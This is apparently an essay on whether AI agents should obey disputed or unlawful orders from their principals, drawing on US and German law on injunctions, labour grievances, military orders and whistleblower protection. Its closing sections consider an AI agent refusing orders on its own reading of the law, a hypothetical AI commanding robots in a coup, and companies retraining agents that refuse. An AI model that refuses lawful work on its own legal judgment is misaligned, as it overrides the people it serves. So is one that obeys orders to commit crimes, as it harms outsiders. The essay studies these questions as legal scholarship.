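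Lawmakers might still want AI agents to owe their users something, if only for cases like the overpriced purchase. Kolt suggests that an overarching fiduciary duty of loyalty to the principal should govern AI agents' discretion. If a statute also included a duty to obey, prompts would become exercises of legal power, and the principal's disability would no longer be trivial. The statute would need to limit the duty to lawful instructions, as section 8.09 does. Otherwise, the company could claim that its agent had breached a duty by refusing to commit fraud.

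A statute for AI agents should not copy the human rule word for word. The version in *American Jurisprudence* frees agents from instructions that may expose *the agent* to sanctions. Riedl and Desai observe that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, whereas software agents cannot. An AI agent that had legal duties but could not be punished for breaking them would therefore never qualify for the exemption. The statute should instead make the exemption depend on whether the act is unlawful.

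Most recent work on agency law and AI does not try to settle what a principal has the power to order. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and does not examine its legal application to AI agents. Desai and Riedl reject direct application and treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can pursue through training and through software interfaces that limit what an agent can do. Under their approach, Section 8.09 is advice to designers. An agent built on that advice would refuse to change the invoice, but its refusal would not show that the company lacked the legal power to order the change.

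Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, goes further and calls the agency relationship "actively unhelpful" for the most autonomous systems, because it presumes that the AI itself has some underlying responsibility. A statute that made the AI a legal actor would give it that responsibility. But the statute would then have to set the limits on what a company could order, and its drafters could not assume that agency law would fill any gaps.

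## Must a disputed order be obeyed until someone rules on it?

Some defective orders bind their recipients until a court or another authority sets them aside. Agency law excuses a human agent from unlawful instructions, but people often disagree about whether an instruction is unlawful. A legal system then has to decide whether the agent must obey until the dispute is resolved.

Lawyers distinguish void acts, which never have legal effect, from voidable acts, which have effect until someone cancels them. O'Keefe and colleagues mention contracts obtained by fraud, which stand unless and until the deceived party cancels them. Similarly, the recipient of a provisionally binding order must obey it until an authority sets it aside, even if it was defective from the start. In Hohfeld's terms, the person who gives the order has the power to create a duty, and the recipient has no immunity.

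### Injunctions

The US Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) arose from civil rights marches in Alabama. On Wednesday evening, April 10, 1963, a state judge granted the city an injunction barring 139 people and two organisations from holding marches without a permit, and did so without hearing their side. A city ordinance already required permits, and let officials refuse one for reasons as vague as "good order, morals or convenience". Black ministers went ahead with marches on Good Friday and Easter Sunday without first asking the court to lift the injunction. The judge sentenced eight of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine each for contempt of court, and refused to consider their argument that the ordinance and the injunction were unconstitutional.

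The Supreme Court upheld the sentences, although it accepted that the ordinance and the injunction raised substantial constitutional questions. It approved an older rule that people must obey an injunction "however erroneous the action of the court may be" until that court or a higher one reverses it. The majority reasoned that nobody can be the judge in their own case. The ministers had two days before the first march to ask the court to change its order, and Alabama offered a fast appeal.

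The outcome depended on the kind of command the ministers had disobeyed. An Alabama appeals court had overturned one minister's conviction for breaking the ordinance itself. Chief Justice Warren, dissenting, pointed out that people may test a statute by breaking it and then arguing in court that it is unconstitutional. The city had blocked this defense by getting a judge to copy the ordinance into an injunction.

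The majority required obedience only if the court that issued the injunction had jurisdiction and the injunction was not "transparently invalid". The justices also said that the case would have been quite different if the ministers had first challenged the injunction and met with delay or obstruction. Warren thought this was unrealistic because the marches' significance depended on their dates, so a ruling the following week would have come too late. The city was never going to grant a permit either. When a representative of the ministers' organisation had asked for one, the public safety commissioner replied, "I will picket you over to the City Jail."

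The same rule has protected civil rights. The majority cited a case from Clinton, Tennessee, where a federal court had ordered the high school to desegregate and had forbidden a segregationist to interfere. He told a crowd that the order against him meant nothing, and was convicted of contempt. Lawfare's workshop proceedings list injunctions among the tools that prevent governments from breaking the law. Injunctions work only if officials obey rulings they think are wrong. A law-following agent in a government department should therefore comply with an injunction against the department, even if its principal insists that the judge is wrong.

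In *Walker*, obeying the injunction meant staying off the streets, which was legal. The case therefore offers little guidance on orders to do something that may be illegal.

### Obey now, grieve later

Employers in American workplaces with union contracts benefit from a rule similar to the one for court orders. The New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Ferreri v. New York State Thruway Auth.* (1984) concerned a highway employee who refused to come back for an overnight snow removal shift. Under the "work now, grieve later" rule the court described, an employee whose contract sets up a grievance procedure must obey an order and complain afterwards, even with substantial reason to believe that the order violates the contract.

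The exceptions are orders that are indisputably beyond management's power and orders that would be unusually dangerous to the employee's health or safety. Neither exception applied to the highway employee. The contract's clause on sharing out overtime did not clearly bar compulsory overtime. He had not mentioned health or safety when he refused, and had offered to keep working past the end of his earlier shift. The employer had offered him a motel room and meals for the eight hours in between.

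The usual justification is that work cannot stop for every disagreement. Letter Carrier Connection, a website for postal workers, quotes a 1944 arbitration award's statement that an "industrial plant is not a debating society". The site adds that an employer who accuses a worker of insubordination need not prove that the order was legitimate. A sincere belief that the order broke the rules may not help the worker either. In *AFGE Local 1857 and Sacramento Air Logistics Center, McClellan AFB* (1990), a decision by the FLRA, the agency that oversees labour relations in the US government, an arbitrator had rejected an employee's challenge to a one-day suspension on this ground.

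Arbitrators do not always side with the employer. In another case before the FLRA, a supervisor ordered an examiner to travel to Washington and take a test. The arbitrator declined to apply the rule because the supervisor had no basis in the contract for the order and had left the examiner too little time to use the contract's procedures.

Illegal orders are another exception. The air traffic controllers' union NATCA (2016) describes an employee at Lackland Air Force Base who repeatedly followed the call-in procedure in his union contract instead of the one his boss had ordered. An arbitrator upheld his five-day suspension, reasoning that he had to obey any clear order that was not illegal and did not involve a substantial risk of injury or death. A clerk who refused to backdate an invoice would have a much better case.

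The rule "obey now, grieve later" is tolerable largely because the employee who obeys can complain afterward. If the snow removal order had breached the contract, an arbitrator could have compensated the employee for the lost night. But when an order harms an outsider, such as the tax authority or a customer, the outsider has no grievance procedure and may never learn of the order.

### Germany's experiment with provisional obedience

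In 2012 the Fifth Senate, a panel of Germany's Federal Labour Court, adopted a similar rule without a union contract to support it. German employers may decide the content, place and time of work, but they must use "reasonable discretion", which means weighing the employee's interests fairly against their own. The Fifth Senate held that employees could not ignore an instruction that failed this test, known as an inequitable instruction. They had to challenge it in court and obey it until a final judgment released them.

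The Tenth Senate of the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court, disagreed in a case about a property clerk in Dortmund (*10 AZR 330/16 (A)*, 2017). His employer dismissed him in 2013 for allegedly cheating on his working hours, but he challenged the dismissal and won. A member of his team then wrote that the team refused to work with him. In February 2015 the employer ordered him to Berlin for about six months. He did not go, and the employer issued two warnings, stopped his pay and dismissed him again. It argued that he should initially have gone to Berlin even if the transfer was inequitable.

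One senate of the Bundesarbeitsgericht cannot simply depart from another's ruling, so in June 2017 the Tenth Senate asked the Fifth whether it stood by its view. The Fifth replied in September that it did not (*5 AS 7/17*). In October the Tenth Senate held in its final judgment that the clerk had never been bound to go to Berlin, even provisionally, and that the employer had to remove the warnings from his file (*10 AZR 330/16*).

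The judges found nothing in the statute to support provisional obedience. They noted that when the legislature wants workers to obey at once, it says so, as it has for ships' crews. Their main practical argument was that the 2012 rule let employers give inequitable instructions without any risk. Employees who refused could lose their jobs, and if they obeyed, a later ruling in their favour would change almost nothing. The judges thought it not entirely unfair to call this a playground for employers who wanted to get rid of staff. Without the rule, both sides take a risk when an employee refuses. If a court finds the instruction fair, the employer can impose sanctions and need not pay for the missed work. If the court finds it inequitable, the employer generally owes the wages and cannot demand that the employee make up the time.

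The instructions in these cases, such as an order to work in Berlin, were allegedly inequitable but not criminal. Even the 2012 rule exempted instructions that were invalid for reasons other than inequity, so it probably never required anyone to commit a crime while waiting for a judgment.

### Orders to soldiers

Armies need prompt obedience more than employers do, and military orders can do far more harm. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it at their own peril. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who suspects an order is unlawful but cannot point to an obvious defect therefore takes a considerable risk by refusing.

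German law distinguishes orders that soldiers may refuse from orders that they must refuse. Both rules are in section 11 of the Soldiers Act, which the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, quotes in its material on orders and obedience. Ignoring an order is not disobedience if the order violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. For example, a soldier told to wash an officer's private car may do it or decline. But a soldier must not obey an order if carrying it out would be a crime.

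The military criminal code, the *Wehrstrafgesetz (WStG)* (1957), treats both kinds of order as not binding. For soldiers, this supplies the premise missing from the argument about the backdated invoice, that an order to commit a crime creates no duty to obey.

Under the code, a soldier who obeys an order to commit a crime is guilty only if he recognised that the act was unlawful, or if this was obvious from what he knew. Germany's highest criminal court, the Bundesgerichtshof, considered what counts as obvious in *1 StR 158/08* (2009), a case about mock hostage-takings in which soldiers degraded their subordinates. A soldier who refuses a lawful order because he wrongly thinks it would involve a crime is not punished if he could not have avoided the mistake. If he wrongly thinks the order is invalid for some lesser reason, he must usually also show that he could not have been expected to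 file a formal complaint instead.

A German soldier in real doubt about whether an order is criminal therefore has some protection either way. The employment rules are harsher, because an honest mistake about a transfer to Berlin can cost the employee their pay. (Some employment statutes protect workers who refuse because of a reasonable but mistaken belief.)

The rules distribute the risk of error as follows.

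| Rule | The recipient refuses, and the order was defective | The recipient refuses, and the order was valid | The recipient obeys, and the order was defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| US injunctions | Punishment for contempt, unless the order was transparently invalid or another exception applies | Punishment for contempt | The recipient bears any loss that a later ruling cannot undo. |
| US labour arbitration | Discipline, unless an exception applies | Discipline | The employee can file a grievance. |
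| German employment law since 2017 | No sanction, and the employer generally owes the wages | Possible sanctions and no wages | The employer has received the work it wanted. |
| German soldiers ordered to commit a crime | No offence | No punishment if a belief that the act was criminal was an unavoidable mistake | Guilt if the soldier knew, or if it was obvious |

### An AI agent cannot grieve later

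Lawmakers who gave AI agents a duty to obey their principals could choose any of these models for disputed orders. Provisional obedience keeps legal decisions with humans, but the duty to obey ends only when someone obtains a ruling. An AI agent cannot file a motion or a grievance, and the company that gave the order has no reason to go to court if the agent is already obeying it. The order would therefore bind the agent indefinitely unless the law let someone else challenge it.

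The rules for people also rely on penalties for mistakes. The clerk in Dortmund had wages to lose, which gave him a reason to think carefully before refusing. An AI agent has no wages, so its principal, its developer or the people it harms bear the consequences of its errors. For an AI agent, a rule about disputed orders is mainly an instruction to its designers about how it should act when the law is unclear.

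O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open but discuss two answers. One is for the agent to rely on its own reading of the law. They worry that the agent might act on radically unorthodox conclusions, which could threaten the stability of the legal order. Some cases may also have no right answer.

They find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because this ties its decisions to an authority that people already accept. American federal courts do something similar when state law is unclear. They make an "*Erie* guess" about what the state's highest court would decide. However, a judge making an *Erie* guess may not reason that the swing vote on the state court is easy to bribe. Likewise, an AI agent should not count an act as lawful because it could hide the evidence, intimidate the jury or persuade the president to pardon it.

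Predicting how courts would rule doesn't work well for rules they rarely get to apply. Many legal limits on the US executive branch are of this kind, so an agent working there would often have no likely ruling to predict. The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and usually delegates it to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute requiring law-following agents in government would intrude on that authority if the agents could reject the president's interpretation.

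The agent could also defer to whichever human has authority to interpret the law. Davidson tests this option with a hypothetical general, Rennick, who commands a corps of armed robots, drones and driverless vehicles through an AI that coordinates them. Rennick claims that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. He orders the AI to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam congressional communications and disperse protesters. A law-following AI would presumably refuse the order.

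In a second version, Rennick presents a genuine memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel concluding that the deployment is lawful under the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops inside the country. The AI finds the reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It doesn't know that the office's new head is an associate of Rennick's. If it obeys, it may be helping with a coup that the Supreme Court would regard as illegal, but refusing would put its own legal judgment above that of the office whose job is to advise the executive branch.

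### How much should the agent defer?

The best argument for deference is that an AI's mistakes can spread much further than a person's. If one clerk misreads a regulation, others may still read it correctly, but copies of the same AI model are likely to make the same error everywhere at once. If a government used one model to pay pensions, and the model wrongly treated the payments as legally unauthorized, every pension might stop on the same day. Such an error could prevent an elected government from carrying out a lawful policy, even if its lawyers considered the policy lawful.

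Deference to courts can spread errors too. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge changing how every law-following agent interprets a rule. The judge's peculiar views would have enormous effects, and judges would face more pressure. They suggest sending disputes about such agents to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress has used three-judge panels for certain election cases. If such a panel could rule quickly, it might also shorten the period in which an agent provisionally obeys or refuses a disputed order.

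The case against obeying a disputed order is strongest when the order requires immediate action and the harm would be permanent. If the AI in Davidson's example sends the corps to Washington, a court may be unable to rule against Rennick afterwards. If it refuses, the president can still confirm that the Insurrection Act applies, and a court can still hear the dispute. Refusal also carries a risk, because a real insurrection might spread during the delay. But refusing usually leaves more for humans to decide later, provided the AI only declines to act and doesn't start enforcing its own view of the law.

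It also matters whose opinion the agent is asked to accept. The majority in *Walker* objected to protesters judging their own case, and the same objection applies to a principal who gives an order of doubtful legality and then supplies a legal opinion from a friendly office. The Office of Legal Counsel has authority within the executive branch, so its opinion should count for a good deal in ordinary matters. Its approval is a weaker reason to send armed robots against Congress, which belongs to another branch.

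A sensible rule would therefore require more deference when an independent body has ruled, when the agent's doubts are slight and when a later decision could undo the damage, and less when the illegality is plain or the harm is grave and irreversible. This is vaguer than "always obey" or "always refuse", and designers would have to decide many cases in advance. Still, *Walker* and the arbitration cases already allow exceptions for obvious defects, and the arbitrators also allow one for physical danger.

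In Davidson's third example, an AI receives a fully lawful order to connect a country's whole automated military to a single terminal. Anyone who held the terminal, including a thief, could then direct all of it. No rule about disputed legality solves this problem, because a law-following AI has no legal ground to refuse the order.

Nor should a law-following agent refuse every action that it predicts may be unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt such a rule, because the law is often hard to predict and legal systems need some disobedience to develop. Warren's point about statutes is an example, since courts would have fewer chances to strike down a doubtful statute if nobody ever broke it.

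### An invoice with a doubtful date

Suppose a company finished a job on December 30 and its AI bookkeeping agent drew up the invoice on January 4. The finance director tells the agent to date the invoice December 30, which would lower the company's tax bill. The tax statute doesn't make clear which date is correct, and no court has ruled on the point.

An agent that relied on its own reading might decide that only January 4 is lawful and refuse. If it were wrong, every company using the same model could overpay its tax. An agent that predicted a court's ruling might estimate a 60 per cent chance that a court would accept December 30. It would then need a rule about whether 60 per cent is enough. An agent that deferred would accept the director's view, or perhaps ask an outside tax adviser, who is less likely than the director to care about this year's profits.

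Here the agent has good reason to go along with the director. The sum is probably small, and the company can correct its return and pay the difference if the tax authority disagrees. The agent can also record the date of the work and the date it drew up the invoice, so an inspector can see what happened.

If the director then tells the agent to delete the January date so that nobody can check, the agent should refuse. The law was unclear about which date the company could use for tax, but that does not excuse hiding the facts from the people who would settle the question.

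## What protects an employee who refuses an unlawful order?

An employee who refuses an unlawful order breaches no duty to the employer, but for a long time American employers could still fire the employee for refusing. Most jobs in the United States are "at will", meaning either side can end the employment at any time for almost any reason.

Two provisions of California's Labor Code, both in the footnotes of the California Supreme Court's *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980), show the gap between being free to refuse an order and being protected from dismissal for refusing. One requires employees to follow their employer's directions except where obedience is "impossible or unlawful", so a clerk ordered to backdate an invoice has no duty to do it. The other lets either party end a job that has no fixed term and, taken alone, would let the employer fire the clerk for refusing. In Hohfeld's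 terms, the clerk would have an immunity from the order, while the employer would have a power to end the contract and a privilege to use that power as a punishment.

### How California closed the gap

An employee who refuses or reports an unlawful order is protected by an anti-retaliation rule, which forbids punishing the employee for it or gives a remedy. The California Court of Appeal adopted an early one in *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959). Petermann was a business agent for a Teamsters local, employed for as long as his work was satisfactory. A committee of the state legislature subpoenaed him, and he alleged that the union's secretary-treasurer told him to lie to the committee. The day before the hearing, the secretary-treasurer called his work "highly satisfactory". Petermann answered the committee truthfully, and the union fired him the next day.

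Perjury and soliciting perjury were already crimes, and the court accepted that the threat of prosecution would often deter both employer and employee. It held that the civil law must also limit the employer's freedom to dismiss, because letting an employer make a job depend on committing a felony would encourage crime. Petermann had asked for his salary since the dismissal, but the court said only that the facts he alleged entitled him to "civil relief".

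Gordon Tameny worked for the oil company Arco for 15 years. He alleged that Arco pressed him to threaten and cajole independent service stations around Bakersfield into cutting their prices to a level Arco had chosen, which violated antitrust law and a court decree against the company. He refused, and Arco fired him in 1975, recording the reason as incompetence.

Arco conceded that the firing was unlawful if Tameny's account was true, but argued that he could sue only for breach of contract. A tort claim would let him seek wider compensation and punitive damages. The California Supreme Court allowed the tort claim. It reasoned that the employer's duty is "imposed by law upon all employers" to serve the policies behind the criminal law, and does not depend on any promise in the contract.

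The court held that an employer has no right to demand a criminal act and may not use dismissal to coerce an employee into committing one. Justice Manuel agreed with the result but thought the statute on unlawful directions was enough to support Tameny's claim. The majority treated that statute only as additional support and admitted that it doesn't mention dismissal.

Manuel's shorter argument also needs the premise that an employer may not use its power to dismiss to get what it has no power to order. That premise is attractive but not logically necessary. Justice Clark argued in dissent that the legislature had made employment terminable at will, listed its own exceptions, and left the courts no room to add more.

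### When refusal must be the only reason

The Texas Supreme Court adopted a much narrower rule in *Sabine Pilot Service Inc. v. Hauck* (1985). Michael Hauck, a deckhand, testified that his employer told him to pump the boat's bilges into the water every day. He noticed a placard on board stating that this was illegal, called the Coast Guard to check, and refused. He said the company fired him for refusing. The company said it fired him because he would not swab the deck or keep a radio watch.

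By then, courts in 22 states had made exceptions to at-will employment. The Texas Supreme Court made one only for employees fired *solely* for refusing to perform an illegal act, and based it on laws that carry criminal penalties. The employee has to prove that the employer had no other reason. In *Ran Ken, Inc. v. Schlapper*, for example, an employee said that her company had fired her for refusing to prepare an illegal invoice, and the trial judge asked the jury whether this was the company's sole reason.

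The sole-cause test makes it easy for employers to escape liability. The Fifth Circuit's *Fitch v. Reliant Pharmaceuticals* quotes the Texas rule that an employer is not liable if it fired someone both for refusing to break the law and for a legitimate reason. If Hauck had also neglected the deck and been fired partly for that, he would have lost his case, even if pumping the bilges would have saved his job.

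Other states' rules are more favorable to employees. In Washington State, according to Justice Kilgarlin's concurrence in Hauck's case, the employee first has to show that the dismissal may have violated public policy, and the employer must then prove that it acted for a different reason. The majority left the remedy open, but Kilgarlin suggested past and future wages, lost retirement benefits and punitive damages.

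An employee in Texas must also have at least suspected that the act was illegal. In the Fifth Circuit's *Gauthier v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (2025), a plant worker had given a written statement about a hydrocarbon leak. A manager asked whether he would change it, and he declined. Goodyear then fired him for failing to report the leak and fabricating work orders to cover it up. He argued that the company was really punishing him for refusing to help it escape a regulatory fine. He lost because he admitted that he hadn't suspected anything illegal when he refused.

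### New York and the reasonable-belief test

The New York Court of Appeals declined to create any such tort in *Murphy v. American Home Prod* (1983). Joseph Murphy, an assistant treasurer, said he had told top management about at least $50 million in illegal manipulation of pension reserves, which inflated the company's growth and its executives' bonuses, and that he had refused to take part. The company fired him in 1980, when he was 59.

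The New York Court of Appeals dismissed Murphy's claim for wrongful discharge, holding that he had no remedy even if the company had fired him for refusing to falsify its accounts. It thought the legislature was better equipped to hear from everyone affected and to set standards for different kinds of job. Murphy also argued that every employment contract contains an implied promise of good faith, but the court said it could not read in a promise that would destroy the employer's right to end the contract at will. He could continue with his age discrimination claim because a statute covered it.

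In 1984 the legislature passed section 740 of the New York Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, but at first it mainly covered violations that endangered public health or safety, so it would not have helped Murphy. The version in force since January 2022 is much broader. It protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that the employee reasonably believes to be illegal. It covers breaches of regulations and court orders as well as statutes. It forbids dismissal and other retaliation, including demotion, threats and reporting the employee to the immigration authorities. A court can order the employer to reinstate the employee and to pay lost wages, legal costs and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It can add punitive damages if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton.

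Reasonable belief would have mattered in Murphy's case, because a lower court thought he was disputing an accounting judgment rather than exposing false entries. Under the current statute, he could win without proving that the entries were illegal.

Section 5.02 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Employment Law (2015) takes a similar approach. Under it, an employer is liable for firing an employee who refuses, in a reasonable manner, to do something that the employee reasonably and in good faith believes is illegal. The Goodyear worker would fail this test too, because he had no such belief when he refused. But a clerk who refuses to put a doubtful date on an invoice might pass, even if a court later accepts the date. The same clerk would lose in Texas, where the act must actually be illegal.

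### The federal right to disobey

Until the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, federal employees in the United States had to "comply, then grieve", much like workers under many union contracts. Now, under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), officials may not take or threaten a personnel action against employees for refusing an order that would make them "violate a law". Managers' associations had warned Congress against a broad right to disobey. An explanatory statement described the result as a balance between citizens' right to a law-abiding government and managers' wish to prevent insubordination.

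The Federal Circuit read the word "law" in this provision narrowly in *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016). Timothy Rainey oversaw a contract for a State Department training programme in Africa. His supervisor ordered him to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dropped. Rainey refused because he thought the order would breach the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, and he lost his contract duties in 2013. The court held that the provision did not protect him because "a law" means a statute, not a regulation. The judges relied on a recent Supreme Court decision about the neighbouring provision on disclosures, and on Congress's use of "law, rule, or regulation" eight lines earlier. They conceded that Rainey's policy arguments had some force and invited Congress to change the text.

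In 2017, Congress extended the protection to federal employees who refuse orders that would violate a rule or regulation. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's report on the bill, *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), recommended adding the words "rule, or regulation" after "law". It noted that employees had not often invoked the provision. The Congressional Budget Office expected few new cases and estimated that even a 20 per cent increase would cost less than $500,000 a year. President Trump signed the bill, which overturned the decision against Rainey, according to the National Law Review's *Congress Strengthens Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*.

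The federal rule covers more than dismissal. A "personnel action" can also be a transfer, a poor evaluation, an order to take a psychiatric test or, as in Rainey's case, a significant change in duties. An employee who discloses wrongdoing needs only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred. The provision on refusals has no such wording, however, so on its face it does not protect an employee who honestly but mistakenly believes an order is unlawful. The section also excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies, where an unlawful order could do exceptional harm.

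In 2026 the protection became less secure for some officials. A rule from OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, took effect on March 9 and lets agencies move career posts that influence policy into an at-will category called Schedule Policy/Career. The president must designate the posts in a separate executive order. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank which opposed it, estimates that the rule covers about 50,000 employees, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce.

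Officials in these posts cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that heard Rainey's case. They can still sue in a district court over discrimination or retaliation, according to FedManager, a news site for federal managers. Agencies must write internal policies that forbid the same practices as section 2302(b), and OPM has published a template. A commentary in the National Law Review objects that the head of the agency or its general counsel will decide the complaints, so that "the fox is guarding the hen house". This objection is particularly serious for refusals, because the order may have come from the head of the agency.

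### Where an employer needs a reason to dismiss

In Germany, employees have considerable protection when an order is not binding. Except in small businesses and during the first six months of a job, an employer needs a justification to dismiss someone, such as misconduct, and refusing a non-binding order is not misconduct. This is why the Dortmund clerk who refused to move to Berlin could make his employer remove the warnings from his file. An American at-will employer can dismiss someone without misconduct, so an employee is not protected from dismissal merely because the order was not binding.

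Germany's Civil Code also has an anti-retaliation rule, section 612a, which bars employers from disadvantaging employees for exercising their rights in a permissible way. A dismissal that breaks this rule is void, but it counts as valid if the employee does not challenge it in court within three weeks.

Under the American tort, a wrongful dismissal still ends the employment. If Tameny's account was true, Arco wronged him by firing him, but he still stopped being an Arco employee in March 1975. Arco kept its power to end the contract and lost only the privilege of using it to punish him for refusing an unlawful order, like Hohfeld's landowner, who can still sell his land after promising not to. German law takes away the power itself, subject to the time limit, and so gives the employee an immunity from the dismissal.

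### What could carry over to an AI agent

Anti-retaliation rules for employees combine several legal relations, which serve different interests.

| Part of the protection | Hohfeld's term | Interest it mainly serves | Could it apply when an AI agent refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer must not punish the refusal. | Duty | The public's interest in obedience to law, and the employee's livelihood | Yes, as a duty on the company |
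| The employee is the one to whom the employer owes this. | Claim | The employee's livelihood | Only if the AI can hold claims, or the company owes the duty to someone else |
| The employee can sue. | Power | Enforcement of the duty | Only if the AI can sue, or someone else has the power |
| The employer must pay lost wages. | Duty and claim | The employee's livelihood | No, because the AI has no wages |
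| The employer must pay a penalty or punitive damages. | Duty | The public's interest in deterring employers | Yes |
| The dismissal has no legal effect (Germany). | Immunity | The employee's livelihood | Hardly, because the AI has no employment contract |

The California Court of Appeal relied almost entirely on the public interest in discouraging perjury and keeping the administration of public affairs honest, and said little about Petermann's livelihood. Congress's explanatory statement mentioned both employees' right to refuse and citizens' right to a law-abiding government. Other courts gave more weight to the employee, reasoning, in the New York Court of Appeals' summary, that people had grown to rely on their jobs and lacked the bargaining power to negotiate any job security.

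Protection also spares employees an unfair choice between risking prosecution if they obey and losing their income if they refuse. An AI agent faces neither danger, so arguments from fairness and livelihood do not apply to it.

The public's interest in protecting employees who refuse unlawful orders also applies to AI agents. A company can commit tax fraud more easily if it can discard or retrain any agent that refuses to take part. The public argument for protecting employees also rested partly on their livelihood, because the threat of dismissal works on people who need their wages. A company doesn't need to threaten an AI agent, since it can try to train the refusal out of it. This is arguably worse for the public, because a clerk who fears dismissal may still refuse or tell someone later, whereas a successfully retrained agent will follow the unlawful order.

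O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Replacing them with obedient AI agents would weaken this safeguard. The federal right to disobey excludes intelligence agencies, and that exclusion would therefore be a poor model for rules about AI, which are most needed where the government's power is greatest.

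Lawmakers could not simply add AI agents to the existing statutes. Section 740 protects an "individual" who works for "wages or other remuneration", and even its extension to independent contractors covers only "natural persons". Compensation is also a problem. Employers in Texas and California can fire an employee who refuses, hire someone more compliant and pay damages, so deterrence depends largely on the size of the damages. An AI agent loses no income, so compensating it only for lost wages would cost the company nothing, and any deterrent would have to come from a penalty or an injunction.

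The tests for liability would need changing too. The requirement in *Gauthier* that the employee suspected something illegal is hard to apply to an agent that declines because of its training, though the agent's written reasoning might show whether it had identified a legal problem. Texas's sole-cause test would be a bigger problem, because a company that retrains its bookkeeping agent will usually also want to improve its speed and accuracy, and either aim would defeat the claim.

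## Are people protected when refusing is their professional duty?

The deckhand and the oil company employee who refused unlawful orders had to obey the criminal law like everyone else. Lawyers also have professional duties, and they can lose their licence for breaking them. A law-following AI resembles a lawyer in that refusing unlawful orders is part of the job its developer built it to do. Some American courts have given lawyers less protection than ordinary employees, even though refusing can be a lawyer's professional duty.

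### Why Illinois gave a lawyer no claim

Roger Balla was general counsel (chief in-house lawyer) at Gambro, which distributed kidney dialysis equipment. In July 1985 its German affiliate warned that an upcoming shipment of dialyzers, which filter patients' blood, did not match the specifications in the package. Some patients might not improve despite treatment. Balla told Gambro's president to reject the shipment because it broke federal regulations. The president did so, but a week later agreed to take the dialyzers and sell them to a customer "who buys only on price". Balla said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale. Gambro fired him on September 4. The next day he reported the shipment to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which seized it.

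In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court accepted that Gambro had apparently fired Balla in retaliation and in violation of clear public policy. An ordinary employee could have sued on those facts, but the court held that Balla could not because he was a lawyer.

The court's main reason was that the duty already protected the public. Illinois's rules of professional conduct required lawyers to reveal what was necessary to prevent a client from causing death or serious injury, so Balla had to report the sale whether or not he could sue afterwards. The court also denied that he faced a choice between his job and his ethics, since lawyers must follow the rules.

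It also worried that employers would confide less in lawyers who might later use the information against them in court. And it thought clients should not have to pay for their lawyers' compliance, because lawyers know they will sometimes have to give up income to protect the integrity of their profession.

Balla was also Gambro's manager of regulatory affairs, a post that a non-lawyer had held before him. He argued that he had learned about the dialyzers in that role and should be able to sue like any other employee. The court found his two roles inseparable. His predecessor could presumably have sued if he had been fired for making the same threat.

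The Illinois rule also denies a claim to lawyers who only refuse. Clark agreed with the result of an earlier appeal, *Herbster* (1986). In that case, an insurance company's chief lawyer said the company had told him to destroy or remove documents that its opponents had requested in lawsuits. He refused, the company fired him, and the court held that he had no claim.

The weak point in *Balla* is its assumption that lawyers will do what their duty requires. A dissenting judge replied that lawyers are as likely as anyone to explain away a duty when obeying it could leave them unable to support their families. The ruling gives lawyers a reason to keep quiet, since speaking up can end their careers and silence will usually save their jobs. If the public's safety depends on lawyers obeying the duty, it is strange to deny them legal protection when they do.

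### California's limited claim

A unanimous California Supreme Court rejected the Illinois approach three years later. Andrew Rose had worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics for 14 years and expected to become a divisional general counsel. He alleged that the company improperly fired him in 1991 for leading an investigation into drug use at its Pomona plant, protesting its failure to investigate the bugging of its security chief's office, and advising that its pay policy might violate federal law and expose it to several hundred million dollars in claims.

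General Dynamics argued that clients may dismiss their lawyers at any time and for any reason. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. Superior Court (Rose)*, Justice Arabian (1994) agreed that the company could always dismiss a lawyer it no longer trusted, and said no court could order it to take Rose back. But it might have to pay damages for the dismissal. Like Arco, the client keeps its power to end the relationship but may lack the privilege of using that power as a punishment.

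The California court thought the professional duty strengthened the case for protection. An outside lawyer with many clients can lose one and still make a living, but an in-house lawyer depends on a single employer. Without a right to sue, the court predicted, in-house lawyers "will almost always find silence the better part of valor". It also called resignation an illusory remedy, because courts do not expect other employees to quit quietly when an employer tells them to break the law.

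The claim that the court allowed is narrow, and it depends on whether the lawyer had to act or merely could.

- If a rule of professional conduct or a statute *required* what the lawyer did, the lawyer can usually sue. Refusing to commit a crime is an example.
- If the rules only *permitted* it, the lawyer can sue only if a non-lawyer could have sued on the same facts and some statute or ethical rule lifts the usual duty of confidentiality.

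The rule must also be clear and meant to protect the public, and the lawyer must prove that the employer would not have dismissed them otherwise. Rose's complaint cited no ethical rule, so the court let him rewrite it.

To protect client confidences, the court held that a judge must dismiss the lawsuit if the lawyer cannot prove the case without revealing privileged communications. But the privilege does not cover a client who consults a lawyer to plan a crime or fraud, and judges can seal documents or hear evidence in private. The American Bar Association also thinks in-house lawyers may sue and reveal what they need to prove their claims, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Attorney Client Privilege Depends on the Forum*. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, reports that a federal appeals court declined to follow *Balla* in 1997.

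### New York's implied promise

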